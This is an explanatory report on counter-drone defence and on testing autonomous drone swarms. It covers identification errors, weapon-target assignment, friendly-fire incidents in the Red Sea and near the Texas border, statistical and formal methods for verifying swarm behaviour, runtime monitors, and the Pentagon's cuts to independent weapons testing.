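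Shape, sound and movement can show that an object is a drone, but they rarely show who owns it. To find out, crews rely on flight plans, radio calls and a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers a coded radio challenge.

A correct transponder reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The transponder may be broken or switched off, and many small drones don't carry one. Suppose an area has 20 friendly drones for every hostile one, and 90% of the friendly drones reply. Two friendly drones and the hostile one don't reply, so a drone that doesn't reply is still twice as likely to be friendly as hostile.

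### Why most alarms can be false

Identification is the weak step in the sequence because hostile objects are usually rare. Suppose the airfield's system follows 1,000 tracks, 10 of them hostile. Its classifier correctly flags 95% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| Tracks | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 19.8 | 970.2 | 990 |
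| All | 29.3 | 970.7 | 1,000 |

The crew gets about 29 alarms, of which about 10 are real. About two out of three alarms are therefore false, even though the classifier identifies about 98% of all tracks correctly. For nine out of ten alarms to be real, the classifier could flag only about one harmless track in 1,000, instead of one in 50, while still catching the same share of hostile drones.

A much larger share of alarms are real during a large attack. If 500 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, the same classifier raises 475 real alarms and 10 false ones, so 98% are real. A crew that has learned to trust its alarms during air raids would be badly wrong to trust them as much on a quiet night at home. In late 2024, thousands of people in the northeastern United States reported mysterious drones, and investigators concluded that most had seen authorised drones or misidentified other objects.

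A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it has the same error rates, its errors are independent, and the system raises an alarm only when both sensors flag a track. With 10 hostile tracks among 1,000, the crew would get about 9 real alarms and, on average, less than one false alarm. However, the system would miss about one hostile drone in ten, instead of one in twenty with a single sensor.

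Friendly drones undo much of this benefit. Suppose 100 of the 990 harmless tracks are friendly drones, and the classifier wrongly flags 20% of them because they look and sound like hostile ones. With one sensor, the crew gets about 47 alarms, of which only a fifth are real. A second sensor removes nearly all the false alarms from birds, but it may well confirm all those from friendly drones, since both sensors have correctly detected a drone. The crew would then have about 29 alarms, 20 of them caused by friendly drones.

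Matching the tracks to a complete list of friendly flights could remove those 20 alarms. In this example, that would help more than adding another sensor. But other units and agencies have to supply the list, and they may not know that the airfield needs it.

### Ranking threats and matching effectors to them

After identification, the system ranks the threats, typically by how likely each is to be hostile, how much harm it could do and how soon it will arrive. Distance alone is a poor guide to arrival time, because a jet-powered drone 10 kilometres away flying at 500 kilometres an hour and a quadcopter 1 kilometre away flying at 50 kilometres an hour would both arrive in 72 seconds.

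Matching effectors to the ranked threats is known as the weapon-target assignment problem. In its standard form, the aim is to choose the numbers xᵢⱼ that minimise

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

while keeping Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ wᵢ for every i, with each xᵢⱼ a whole number that is zero or more. The symbols mean:

- i is the type of effector, numbered from 1 to m.
- j is the target, numbered from 1 to n.
- Vⱼ is the value of target j, here the harm it will do if it gets through.
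- pᵢⱼ is the probability that one shot from effector type i stops target j.
- xᵢⱼ is how many shots of type i the plan assigns to target j.
- wᵢ is how many shots of type i are available.
- Σⱼ adds up over all targets, and Πᵢ multiplies over all effector types.

Target j has a probability of 1 − pᵢⱼ of surviving one shot. Multiplying these probabilities for all the shots aimed at it gives its probability of surviving them all, if the shots succeed or fail independently. The whole expression is the harm the defenders should still expect after firing.

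Suppose an airfield faces an attack drone with a value of 100 and a scout with a value of 40. The airfield can use its jammer, its gun and one interceptor drone once each.

| Probability of stopping the target | Attack drone | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Gun | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Interceptor drone | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The best plan uses the gun and the interceptor against the attack drone and the jammer against the scout. The expected harm is 100 × 0.5 × 0.3 + 40 × 0.2 = 23. If the crew used all three against the attack drone, the expected harm would be 53.5, because the jammer adds little there and nothing would stop the scout.

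If each effector can fire only once and each target can receive only one shot, the Hungarian method finds the best plan quickly, as it did for the drones searching for a boat. No known method quickly solves every large case of the general problem, so practical software may have to use a good plan instead of the best one.

The standard form also assumes the crew fires all its interceptors at once. With two interceptors that each have a 0.7 probability of success, launching both gives a 91% chance of stopping the target. Launching one and sending the second only if the first misses gives the same 91% chance and uses 1.3 interceptors on average, but the crew needs time to check the result and launch again.

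A more serious limitation is that the formula treats every target as hostile. Let *q* be the probability that a target is hostile, *V* the harm it would do, and *C* the harm from hitting it if it is harmless. Even before counting the cost of ammunition or the danger from falling wreckage, a shot makes sense only if *q* × *V* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *C*. For an alarm in the original example of 1,000 tracks, *q* is 0.32, so *C* must be less than about half of *V*. That condition is easily met if the harmless object would be a party balloon, but rarely if it would be a piloted aircraft, like the allied jets that Patriot missile batteries shot down over Iraq in 2003.

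### What can be undone, and who else may be harmed

The choice of effector partly determines how much harm a mistake does, so a crew that is unsure about a target has good reason to start with one whose effects it can stop or reverse.

| Effector | What the crew can undo | Who else may be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer | They can switch it off, and the drone may recover if it has not crashed | Others who use the same radio or navigation signals, including friendly drones |
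| Gun | Nothing once it has fired | People where stray rounds or wreckage land |
| Laser | They can cut the beam before it burns through, but not repair the damage | People in aircraft beyond the target, or under the wreckage |
| Interceptor drone | They may be able to call it off before impact, if its link works | People under the wreckage of either drone |

Jamming is the easiest response to reverse, but it works only if the drone depends on a signal. *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* (Safronov, November 2026) reports a large electronic warfare system that defends Kyiv against remotely controlled Shaheds. Such a system has much less to disrupt when a drone follows a stored route without a control link. Turning off the jammer can restore the signal, but it can't undo the harm if the jammed drone has fallen on somebody.

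*Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) reports that safety concerns largely kept guns and lasers out of domestic drone defence in the United States. Less than a year and a half before the laser incidents of February 2026, U.S. Northern Command officials said such weapons were not yet an option at home. An army at the front may accept falling debris that would be intolerable over a city.

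### How autonomous interceptor drones are

Interceptor drones now have to catch faster targets. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Jet-powered Shaheds are especially hard to intercept, and about a third of them evaded interception in October, according to *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026).

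Ukrainian manufacturers have responded by building faster interceptors. *SPYS Shahed Hunter Drone Upgraded, Reaches Speeds of Up to 500 km/h* (Safronov, 2026) describes a new production model, and *Upgraded ZIRKA Interceptor Drone Destroys Geran-5 at 400 km/h* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports that another interceptor chased down a jet-powered Geran-5. Neither achievement requires much autonomy, because a human can still pilot a fast drone.

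On December 8, The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) reported Ukraine's announcement that an AI-guided interceptor had hit a Russian Geran-5 head-on, the clearest public example of AI guidance. *Дрон-перехоплювач із ШІ вперше знищив російську «Герань-5» на зустрічному курсі*, from the Ukrainian site Texty, called the hit the first of its kind and linked the interceptor to Perennial Autonomy.

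A head-on attack favours software because it leaves so little time to steer. If an interceptor flying at 500 kilometres an hour chases a target flying at 400, the gap closes at 100 kilometres an hour, and a pilot whose camera picks up the target 500 metres ahead has 18 seconds to steer. If the two fly towards each other, the gap closes at 900 kilometres an hour and the pilot has two seconds. That is barely enough time for a person to make one correction, while software can make many each second.

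Steering into a target is a different task from choosing it. The term "AI-guided" fairly describes an interceptor whether an operator or its own software picked the target. The December kill is good evidence that software can handle the final approach, but not that software chose the target.

This difference will matter more as more drones share the same airspace. Militarnyi's *Russians Begin Using Upyr-PVO Drones to Intercept Ukrainian Long-Range UAVs* (2026) reports that Russia first used its Upyr-PVO interceptor in combat in November, against a large attack by Ukrainian long-range drones. Both sides now have attack drones and interceptors in flight. If an interceptor locks onto the wrong drone two seconds before impact, its operator has almost no chance to correct it, so the identification has to be right before launch or during the approach.

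### The frigate Hessen and the American drone

On February 26, 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Red Sea, and both missed, according to The War Zone's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones*. The ship had arrived days earlier for Operation Aspides, a European Union mission to protect merchant ships from Yemen's Houthi rebels. The United States was leading Operation Prosperity Guardian, a separate mission in the same waters.

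A navy spokesperson told Schogol (2024), in *German warship accidentally fires at U.S. drone over Red Sea*, that the German ship's radar detected the U.S. Reaper drone but the crew could not identify it. The drone's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder was off. That was weak evidence of hostility, and the crew also asked their allies about the drone.

Accounts differ on how the allies responded. Naval News' *Missile Woes For German Navy Amid Red Sea Operation* reports that liaison staff with Prosperity Guardian said the drone was not theirs. *"Hesse" on fire*, in the German naval magazine marineforum, reports that enquiries to both missions produced no result. It also quotes a parliamentary briefing, according to which an identification call failed and the ship informed allied ships and aircraft before it acted. The public record doesn't show whether the crew had a "no" or no answer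 at all, which are very different grounds for firing.

It is also unclear whose mission the Reaper was flying. According to DW's *German navy almost shot down US drone over Red Sea* (2024), Der Spiegel suggested that it may have been on an unrelated American counter-terrorism mission, which would explain why Prosperity Guardian's staff did not recognise it. But a US official told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for its article *German Navy Mistakenly Fires Missiles at USAF MQ-9 Over Red Sea*, that it was flying for Prosperity Guardian. If so, and if the staff did deny that it was theirs, the mission failed to recognise its own drone.

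On either account, coordination was the main failure. The radar found a real drone, and nothing public suggests that software mislabelled it. The crew may share some of the blame. marineforum notes that the Reaper flew slowly past the ship, not straight at it, which made it harder to hit but was also a reason to rank it lower as a threat. But the crew made enquiries and, according to the briefing, followed their rules of engagement.

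A separate technical fault then helped save the drone. Germany's defence ministry said the fault was in how the frigate guided the missiles, not in the missiles themselves, in a statement that Naval News added to its report. According to the briefing, the problem was in an onboard radar system, which the crew quickly fixed. On February 27 the Hessen shot down two Houthi drones, one with its 76-millimetre gun and one with a short-range missile. A ministry spokesman said the crew used different weapons because the drones were at different ranges.

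### The lasers near the Texas border

Two years later, American forces made two mistakes with lasers in one month. In early February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fired a laser borrowed from the Pentagon at what it thought was a Mexican cartel's drone near El Paso. A US official told NPR that the object now appears to have been a Mylar party balloon (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) also says that CBP shot down Mylar balloons. But Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) states that CBP's laser did not hit a target.

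Identification failed at El Paso, but outsiders can't tell whether a sensor, the software or a person first mistook the balloon for a drone. Senator Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, wrote in a letter to three inspectors general that the administration has said the incidents are classified (Duckworth (2026)). In principle, a balloon should be one of the easier objects to rule out, because it has no propellers or radio link and drifts with the wind. Officials have reason to expect drones there, since they have reported more than 1,000 incursions a month at the southern border. But a crew can't tell from that figure how many balloons, birds and government drones are also in the air.

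The FAA and the Pentagon also coordinated poorly. The FAA closed El Paso's airspace on the night of February 10 for what was supposed to be ten days, but reopened it within hours. Officials told reporters that the agency feared the laser could endanger air traffic, according to DW. The White House blamed the closure on cartel drones. According to Duckworth, the FAA said the Pentagon had not supplied the data the agency needed for a safety assessment. A Pentagon nominee claimed that there had been 14 months of coordination and that FAA approval was unnecessary, but the FAA's administrator told a closed briefing that "it was not well coordinated". Better coordination could have prevented the sudden closure, but it probably would not have helped identify the balloon, because nobody would have filed a flight plan for it.

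On February 25, soldiers near Fort Hancock, Texas, used a laser to shoot down a small Customs and Border Protection (CBP) drone. In a joint statement quoted in CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas*, the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace. CBP had launched it without notifying the military task force at the border, according to DefenseScoop.

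Here the system had found a real drone, so the main failure was again coordination. The soldiers wrongly judged it to be a threat because they didn't know it belonged to CBP. DroneXL (2026) relays a Pentagon official's account of a preliminary internal report that blamed CBP for not giving notice. The Pentagon has an interest in that conclusion, and the public evidence doesn't show how hard the soldiers tried to find the drone's owner before they fired.

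The government's first remedy addressed a different danger, that the laser might harm passenger aircraft. On March 7 and 8, officials tested an Army high-energy laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They fired it for several seconds at part of an old Boeing 767 and flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that the laser would not fire. Once, the laser shut itself off because it picked up the signal of an uninvolved aircraft approaching Albuquerque, miles away. In April the FAA (2026) concluded that such lasers "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft".

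That evidence is useful for judging the safety of airliners, at least those that broadcast a signal, but it is of little use for judging whether a crew will mistake a balloon or another agency's drone for an enemy. A shut-off triggered by aircraft signals also cannot protect objects that don't send them.

On November 9, five federal departments announced an agreement on counter-drone systems that addresses the problem more directly. It covers technical requirements, field testing and data sharing, and the FAA will quickly assess the risks of proposed systems, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Sign Counter-Drone Agreement Led by White House Task Force* (2026). *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) links the agreement to a recent surge in unauthorised flights over sensitive American sites. Data sharing could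 prevent another incident like the one at Fort Hancock if it includes each agency's own drone flights and the information reaches the crew before they fire.

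## Testing whether the behaviour is predictable

A demand that a swarm "behave predictably" cannot be tested until someone turns it into statements that a trial can prove wrong. The laser test at White Sands had a clear criterion for failure, which was firing with an aircraft behind the target.

Holland Michel's 2020 study for the UN's disarmament research institute separates the predictability of the technology from predictability in operation. A technology is predictable if it performs in use as it did in testing, and it is predictable in operation if people can foresee what it will do in a particular place. A search swarm might find nine out of ten boats in every exercise even though nobody could say beforehand where each drone would fly, because the routes depend on the wind, the waves and what the drones see on the way. Repeated trials can measure how consistent the results are, but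 testing whether the behaviour was foreseeable requires people to forecast it beforehand.

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability by how far one can say what an AI system will do, whether or not the outcome is correct. A swarm that finds a boat by a route its operator did not expect is therefore unpredictable in that respect, even though it succeeded. Such surprises hardly matter in a sea search, but they matter a great deal if the drones are armed or share airspace with airliners.

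### Requirements a swarm can fail

Suppose an army wants 50 unarmed drones to search a valley. Its testers could write the requirements like this, before the first flight:

| Requirement | How to test it | The swarm fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Stated operating conditions: wind up to 10 metres a second, up to 30% of messages lost, up to ten drones lost | Push conditions past each limit | The operator gets no warning |
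| Bounds on the group | Fly at the edges of the stated conditions | A drone strays more than 50 metres outside the valley, two drones come within 5 metres of each other, or the swarm searches less than 90% of the valley in 30 minutes |
| A list of known failure modes | Provoke each failure on purpose | A failure differs from its description, or one appears that is not on the list |
| Forecasts by trained operators | Record forecasts before each run and score them afterwards | The forecasts are no better than quoting the average |

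The bounds leave open which drone goes where. They limit what the group does as a whole, which suits emergent behaviour.

The list of failure modes will never be complete. UNIDIR (2021) describes how common data problems cause "known unknown" failures in autonomous systems. Developers can be fairly sure that unfamiliar data will cause mistakes without knowing which ones. A sensible list therefore also includes what the drones must do when an unlisted failure occurs, such as climb to separate heights and return.

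One easy test is to score operators' forecasts of what the swarm will do. Before each run, an operator states the probability of some event, such as the swarm leaving part of the valley unsearched. The tester subtracts the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't) from that probability, squares the difference and averages the squares over all runs. This average is the Brier score, and a lower score means more accurate forecasts.

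Suppose the swarm leaves a gap in 20 of 100 runs, and 16 of those gaps occur in the 20 runs with a strong crosswind. An operator who predicts a 20% chance of a gap every time gets a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better), which shows only that she knows the average. A better-trained operator who has noticed the pattern predicts 80% in a strong crosswind and 5% otherwise, and scores 0.07. The swarm is equally reliable in both cases, but the second operator can foresee most of its failures and send a second search when the crosswind is strong.

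The forecasters should be ordinary trained operators, not the engineers who built the swarm. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that reliability should be tied to a particular task and user, not to the machine alone. The runs should also include terrain the operators have not seen, so that the score does not measure how well they remember the test range.

None of this is standard practice yet. According to *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, Holland Michel recommended developing standardised metrics to grade predictability.

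### What 300 clean trials prove

If the seaside airfield's gun completes 300 independent trials without a failure, testers can say at 95% confidence only that its true failure rate is below 1%. A gun with a 1% failure rate would still have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of completing all 300 trials without a failure.

In general, *n* trials with no failures rule out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ is less than 0.05. The highest rate not ruled out is about 3/*n*, so engineers call this the rule of three.

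| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | One month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Ten months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | Eight years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 820 years |

A failure rate just under 1% would give a 63% chance of at least one failure over 100 engagements. Few airfields would accept that if a failure means firing at a light aircraft. But ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 by trials alone would take longer than the gun is likely to stay in service unchanged.

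A test that allows one failure needs 473 trials, instead of 299, to support the same claim. Testers must choose the number beforehand, because adding trials until the result is good enough lowers the confidence below 95%.

The test can also reject a good gun. One that fails once in 1,000 trials, ten times better than the requirement, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300. A tester who sees one failure should find its cause before deciding whether the gun is unreliable or the failure was bad luck.

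### Trials that are not independent

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, an assumption that swarm tests easily break. If an army flies a swarm of 50 drones six times, a contractor might well present the 300 drone flights as 300 trials. But for a fault in how the group coordinates, there were only six trials, and six trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 39%.

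Weather and software have the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the airfield gun fires ten times a day for 30 days, and the ten trials on any one day succeed or fail together because they share the same light and wind. The testers then have only 30 independent results, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. In real trials, results from the same day are usually only partly correlated. Testers can estimate this correlation and reduce the effective number of trials to match, but it is better to spread the trials over many days, sites and crews.

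### An adversary who picks the conditions

A counter-drone gun's failure rate depends on the conditions it faces as well as the gun itself, and in combat the enemy can choose those conditions. If a decoy makes the gun fire at the wrong object half the time but appears in only 1% of trials, it adds 0.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and the gun still has a fair chance of passing. An enemy who discovers the decoy will use it every time, which raises the failure rate to 50% even though the gun has not changed.

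This is why the danger Senator Gallego raised, that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons, does not show up in an average. More trials of the same kind won't reveal it. Testers need a separate result for each combination of conditions, and the number of trials grows quickly. Four kinds of light, three of weather, three levels of jamming and three sizes of attack make 108 combinations, which would require 32,400 trials at 300 each.

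Testing also requires a team that tries to make the system fail and is free to change its methods as it learns. Its results can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because it looks for the worst cases, but they can show developers what to fix. If the team finds no weakness in a month, that is worth reporting along with what it tried, though a cleverer enemy may still succeed.

### Simulation and how far to believe it

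A computer can run 32,400 trials in a night or two without destroying any drones. It can also repeat a run with only one thing changed, which is impossible on a test range. But a simulation measures the failure rate in the simulated world, which may differ from the real rate.

The recall of 50 drones shows how much a result can depend on one assumption. Three messages reach every drone 99% of the time if losses are independent, but only 77% of the time if jamming blocks drones in groups of ten. A simulation built on either assumption would pass a code inspection, and running it a million times would make the estimate more precise without correcting a wrong assumption.

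Validation means comparing the simulation with real flights. The modellers should predict the results before each flight, because anyone can adjust a model to fit old data. If they predict that the swarm will search 92% of the valley, give or take three percentage points, and it repeatedly searches 84%, the model is wrong. Testers should conduct most of these flights near the limits of the stated conditions, since a model that is accurate on a calm day may still be wrong in a gale.

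Simulated rates of rare failures are much harder to validate. Suppose the simulation gives a failure rate of 0.1% and the gun passes 300 real trials. Those results are consistent with a rate of 0.1%, but also with 0.9%. Testers can instead check the parts of the simulation that produce the failures, such as how often neighbouring drones lose messages together or how far spoofing shifts a position estimate. If those match measurements, the simulated failure rate is more credible, though still less credible than a measured rate.

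### Proofs about swarm rules

Formal verification uses mathematics instead of trials. Engineers model the drones' rules and the events that can affect them, state a property that must always hold, and use software to check that it does in every state the model can reach. If the property fails, the software reports the sequence of events that leads to the failure.

The auction in which drones A, B and C divided three areas of sea is small enough to check by hand. Four messages carry the opening bids: A to B, B to A, B to C, and C to B. Each message either arrives or gets lost, which makes 16 cases. If drones announce each change only once, two drones end up in the Centre area and none in South in exactly the eight cases where C misses B's bid. If the radio lost one message in 1,000, a hundred flights would probably not reveal this fault.

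The engineers then add a rule that B must resend its bid whenever it receives a lower one from C. They check the cases again and find that no single lost message can leave an area unsearched. Two losses still can, if C misses B's first bid and either C's bid or B's repeat is also lost. The engineers have therefore proved that every area gets one drone provided at most one message is lost. No number of trials could support a claim this strong, but the proof holds only under that condition, so a jammer that blocks two messages could still leave an area unsearched without contradicting it.

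This proof also covers only three drones with fixed scores. Each added drone multiplies the number of possible states. A drone on a grid of 100 squares that can face four ways has 400 possible states, so three drones have 64 million combined states and ten have about 10²⁶, far too many to check one by one.

Engineers partly get around the large number of possible states by leaving out detail. If each of 50 drones is in one of five modes, such as searching or returning, there are about 9 × 10³⁴ combinations. Counting only how many drones are in each mode leaves 316,251, which a laptop can handle. The simpler model can show whether the whole swarm could get stuck waiting, but not whether two drones will collide, because it leaves out their positions. For some simple rules, mathematicians can also prove that a property which holds for a small group holds for every larger one, though this is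 harder to do for learned policies.

Most published tests involve few drones. Lott and Honary's simulations of lost messages used four robots, and Swarmer has tested groups of up to 25 drones. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Swarming* (2025) reports flight tests in which nine drones shared target information over a 4G mobile network and worked with different degrees of autonomy in different phases of the mission. Those flights are evidence that nine drones can do this over a mobile network, but they are not a formal proof for nine drones, let alone for 50 under jamming.

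### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking is partway between proof and simulation. As with proof, engineers write a precise model and a precise property, for example that all 50 drones turn for home within 60 seconds of a recall. The software then runs the model many times with random events and counts how often the property holds, rather than checking every state.

The number of runs depends on the accuracy wanted. To estimate a probability to within an error ε, with a chance of at most δ that the estimate is further off than that, it is enough to make

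*N* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, that gives 18,445 runs. The size of the swarm does not appear in the formula, so 500 drones need no more runs than five, although each run takes longer. This makes the method practical for groups far beyond the reach of an exhaustive check.

Making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many runs, or about 1.8 million. An estimate that is accurate to one percentage point can't distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 200. For rare failures, specialists make the dangerous events more common in the model and then correct the result mathematically. The result still applies only to the model, so if the model's jamming is unrealistic, the estimated probability will be too.

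### Runtime monitors

When nobody can prove that complex software is safe, engineers can add a runtime monitor. This is a small, separately tested program that checks the complex software as it runs and takes over when a safety limit is about to be crossed.

Uncrewed Systems Technology describes how engineers can write the control logic of a drone in a swarm as a set of states, with defined triggers that move it from one state to another. For high-risk events, the states and triggers should be deterministic, so that the same trigger always has the same effect, while a search may benefit from some bounded randomness. If an AI system on the mission computer cannot be made deterministic, the autopilot has to be able to bypass it. Extra logic monitors the mission computer and, when it detects a problem, determines whether to enter a safe mode that cuts off the AI.

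A boundary monitor, which stops a drone before it leaves its permitted area, is a simple case. Suppose a drone is flying towards the edge at 20 metres a second, the monitor needs half a second to react, and the drone can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The drone covers 10 metres before it starts braking and 50 metres while it stops, so the monitor must start reacting at least 60 metres from the edge. Engineers can prove that this works whatever the AI has decided, because the calculation depends only on speed, reaction time and braking.

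If a tailwind cuts the drone's braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 77 metres to stop and ends up 17 metres outside its area. The monitor also needs an accurate distance to the edge, which spoofed navigation signals can falsify as easily for the monitor as for the AI. An independent position sensor would help.

More importantly, simple programs can enforce only simple limits. A monitor can check height, distance, time and whether an approval has expired, but not whether an object is a friendly drone, because that requires the same difficult recognition that made the complex software necessary. This problem did not arise with the White Sands laser, because the aircraft broadcast a signal.

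A monitor can also cause harm when it takes over. If the monitors on fifty drones all trigger a climb at once, the drones may collide, which the monitors are meant to prevent. A gun that goes into safe mode during an attack lets the attackers through. Testers therefore need to trigger the monitor on purpose, measure how often it activates without cause, and treat the fallback as part of the behaviour operators must be able to predict.

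### When an update requires new tests

American policy requires most of these kinds of evidence. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic trials "against adaptive adversaries". The trials must include an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. Testers must repeatedly probe a weapon's resistance to cyberattack and, if it uses AI, confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. These requirements apply regardless of the weapon's procurement route or whether the Pentagon's central testers oversee it.

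After the first operational trials, any further change to the system must go through suitable testing, using automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible, to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must look for new operating states, meaning new values of the variables that describe what the system is doing. Each new or revised state gets its own tests, as directed by the Pentagon's operational testing office. A change to the state transition matrix, which sets out how the system can move from one state to another, may require new operational tests of the whole system.

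The airfield gun could have five states: searching, tracking, waiting for approval, firing and safe. Its matrix would then have 25 entries. If an update added a sixth state for saving ammunition during large attacks, the matrix would grow to 36 entries, and testers would have to find out how the gun behaves in the new state and how it enters and leaves that state. Another update might let the gun go straight from tracking to firing. This would change one entry without adding a state, but the gun could then fire without the operator's approval, so officials would have to reconsider the weapon's class as well as its test results.

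Retraining the gun's classifier is a harder case because it can leave the states and the matrix unchanged. The directive still requires tests that the safety features work, but those tests could miss a loss of predictability. For example, a gun that misclassified five in every 100 objects, all of them gulls at dusk, might misclassify only three after an update, but at random times of day. It would be more accurate, but its mistakes would be harder to foresee. Operators should repeat their forecasts after an update, and the developers should tell them what has changed.

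Frequent updates also limit how much statistical evidence testers can gather about each version. Strictly, 300 clean trials are evidence only about the version tested. If the maker changes the software every week and testers manage ten trials a day, no version gets more than 70 trials. Even if all 70 are clean, they support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 4%. Wallach (2016) argued in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* that every fix or new feature can alter a weapon's behaviour and so requires more testing, which no military could afford.

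His argument is strong against a single large program that changes constantly, but weaker if engineers divide the system into parts. A computer can rerun thousands of simulations and all the proofs overnight. If the monitor runs on separate hardware and the update doesn't change it, most of the evidence about its limits still holds. New flights can then focus on what the update was meant to change, plus a sample of everything else in case the update had other effects.

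### The cuts to independent testing

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is central to these rules. It sets standards for operational trials, approves test plans for major programmes and decides how much retesting a changed weapon needs. Congress created it in 1983. A letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) traces DOT&E's origins to scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. According to CBS News, no weapon system can legally go into full production without DOT&E's approval.

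On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The starting figures differ with the method of counting. Defense One (2025) reported a reduction from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, while Warren's letter has the authorised civilian positions falling from 126 to 30. The appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, gives these numbers of authorised civilian positions:

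| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office recovered some of its staff, mostly in cyber and space, but land warfare still had about a quarter of its former positions. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the remaining staff said they had gaps in their electronic warfare expertise, a particular problem for judging how drones and counter-drone systems cope with jamming. The reorganisation also closed a directorate that handled emerging technologies.

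The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. The cuts were one reason, but some programmes had also finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The way the list shrank still raised suspicion. According to Senator Warren's office (2025), the Pentagon sent lawmakers a list of 251 programmes, and two days later the testing office removed 94 of them from its website and backdated the new list to July.

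For drones, fast-track programmes matter more than the total. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, which skips some of the usual procurement steps. Staff told auditors that the armed forces might use this pathway to avoid operational testing. The directive requires the same realistic trials for an autonomous weapon on the fast track as for any other, but the service that wants the weapon may be the only one checking that they took place.

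### Fielding sooner or testing longer

Hegseth defended the cuts by arguing that the office did redundant work not required by law and slowed the delivery of good weapons. He projected that the cuts would save $300 million a year. In a speech that November, quoted by Military Times, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

Delaying a counter-drone gun for testing carries its own risk. Suppose a base faces a 4% chance each month of a damaging drone attack, and a new gun would stop half of such attacks. Each month of testing then adds a 2% chance of damage that the gun could have prevented. The first 300 trials take a month and are probably worth the delay, since they would expose most common faults. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take another nine months and add a further risk of about 17%. Waiting that long would be a mistake if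 the gun's worst plausible failure is missing a drone, but it might be justified if the gun could plausibly shoot down an airliner.

Reformers can also point to waste in the old system. In an earlier audit, GAO recommended involving testers sooner and testing in repeated rounds, using digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep updated to match a real system. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Warren's letter, it had carried out none of them by August 2026. Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone systems also aims to reduce duplicated work. According to Vincent, the counter-drone task force will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so a base should not have to study a jammer's risks from scratch if another base has already studied them. The June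 presidential memorandum also ordered an AI test range and standard testing methods, according to ARI, an American advocacy group.

These measures could make testing faster without making it less independent. By contrast, former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the staff cuts could speed up fielding but risked removing a critical independent check. The gain in speed is doubtful where the office still has to approve test plans. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle. A halted support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

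Independent testing matters because much of the evidence depends on judgement. Someone has to decide whether 50 drones flown six times count as 300 trials or six, whether the jamming was realistic and whether an odd result was a failure. A contractor or a programme manager with a deadline has reason to choose the answer that favours the system each time, and may sincerely believe it is correct.

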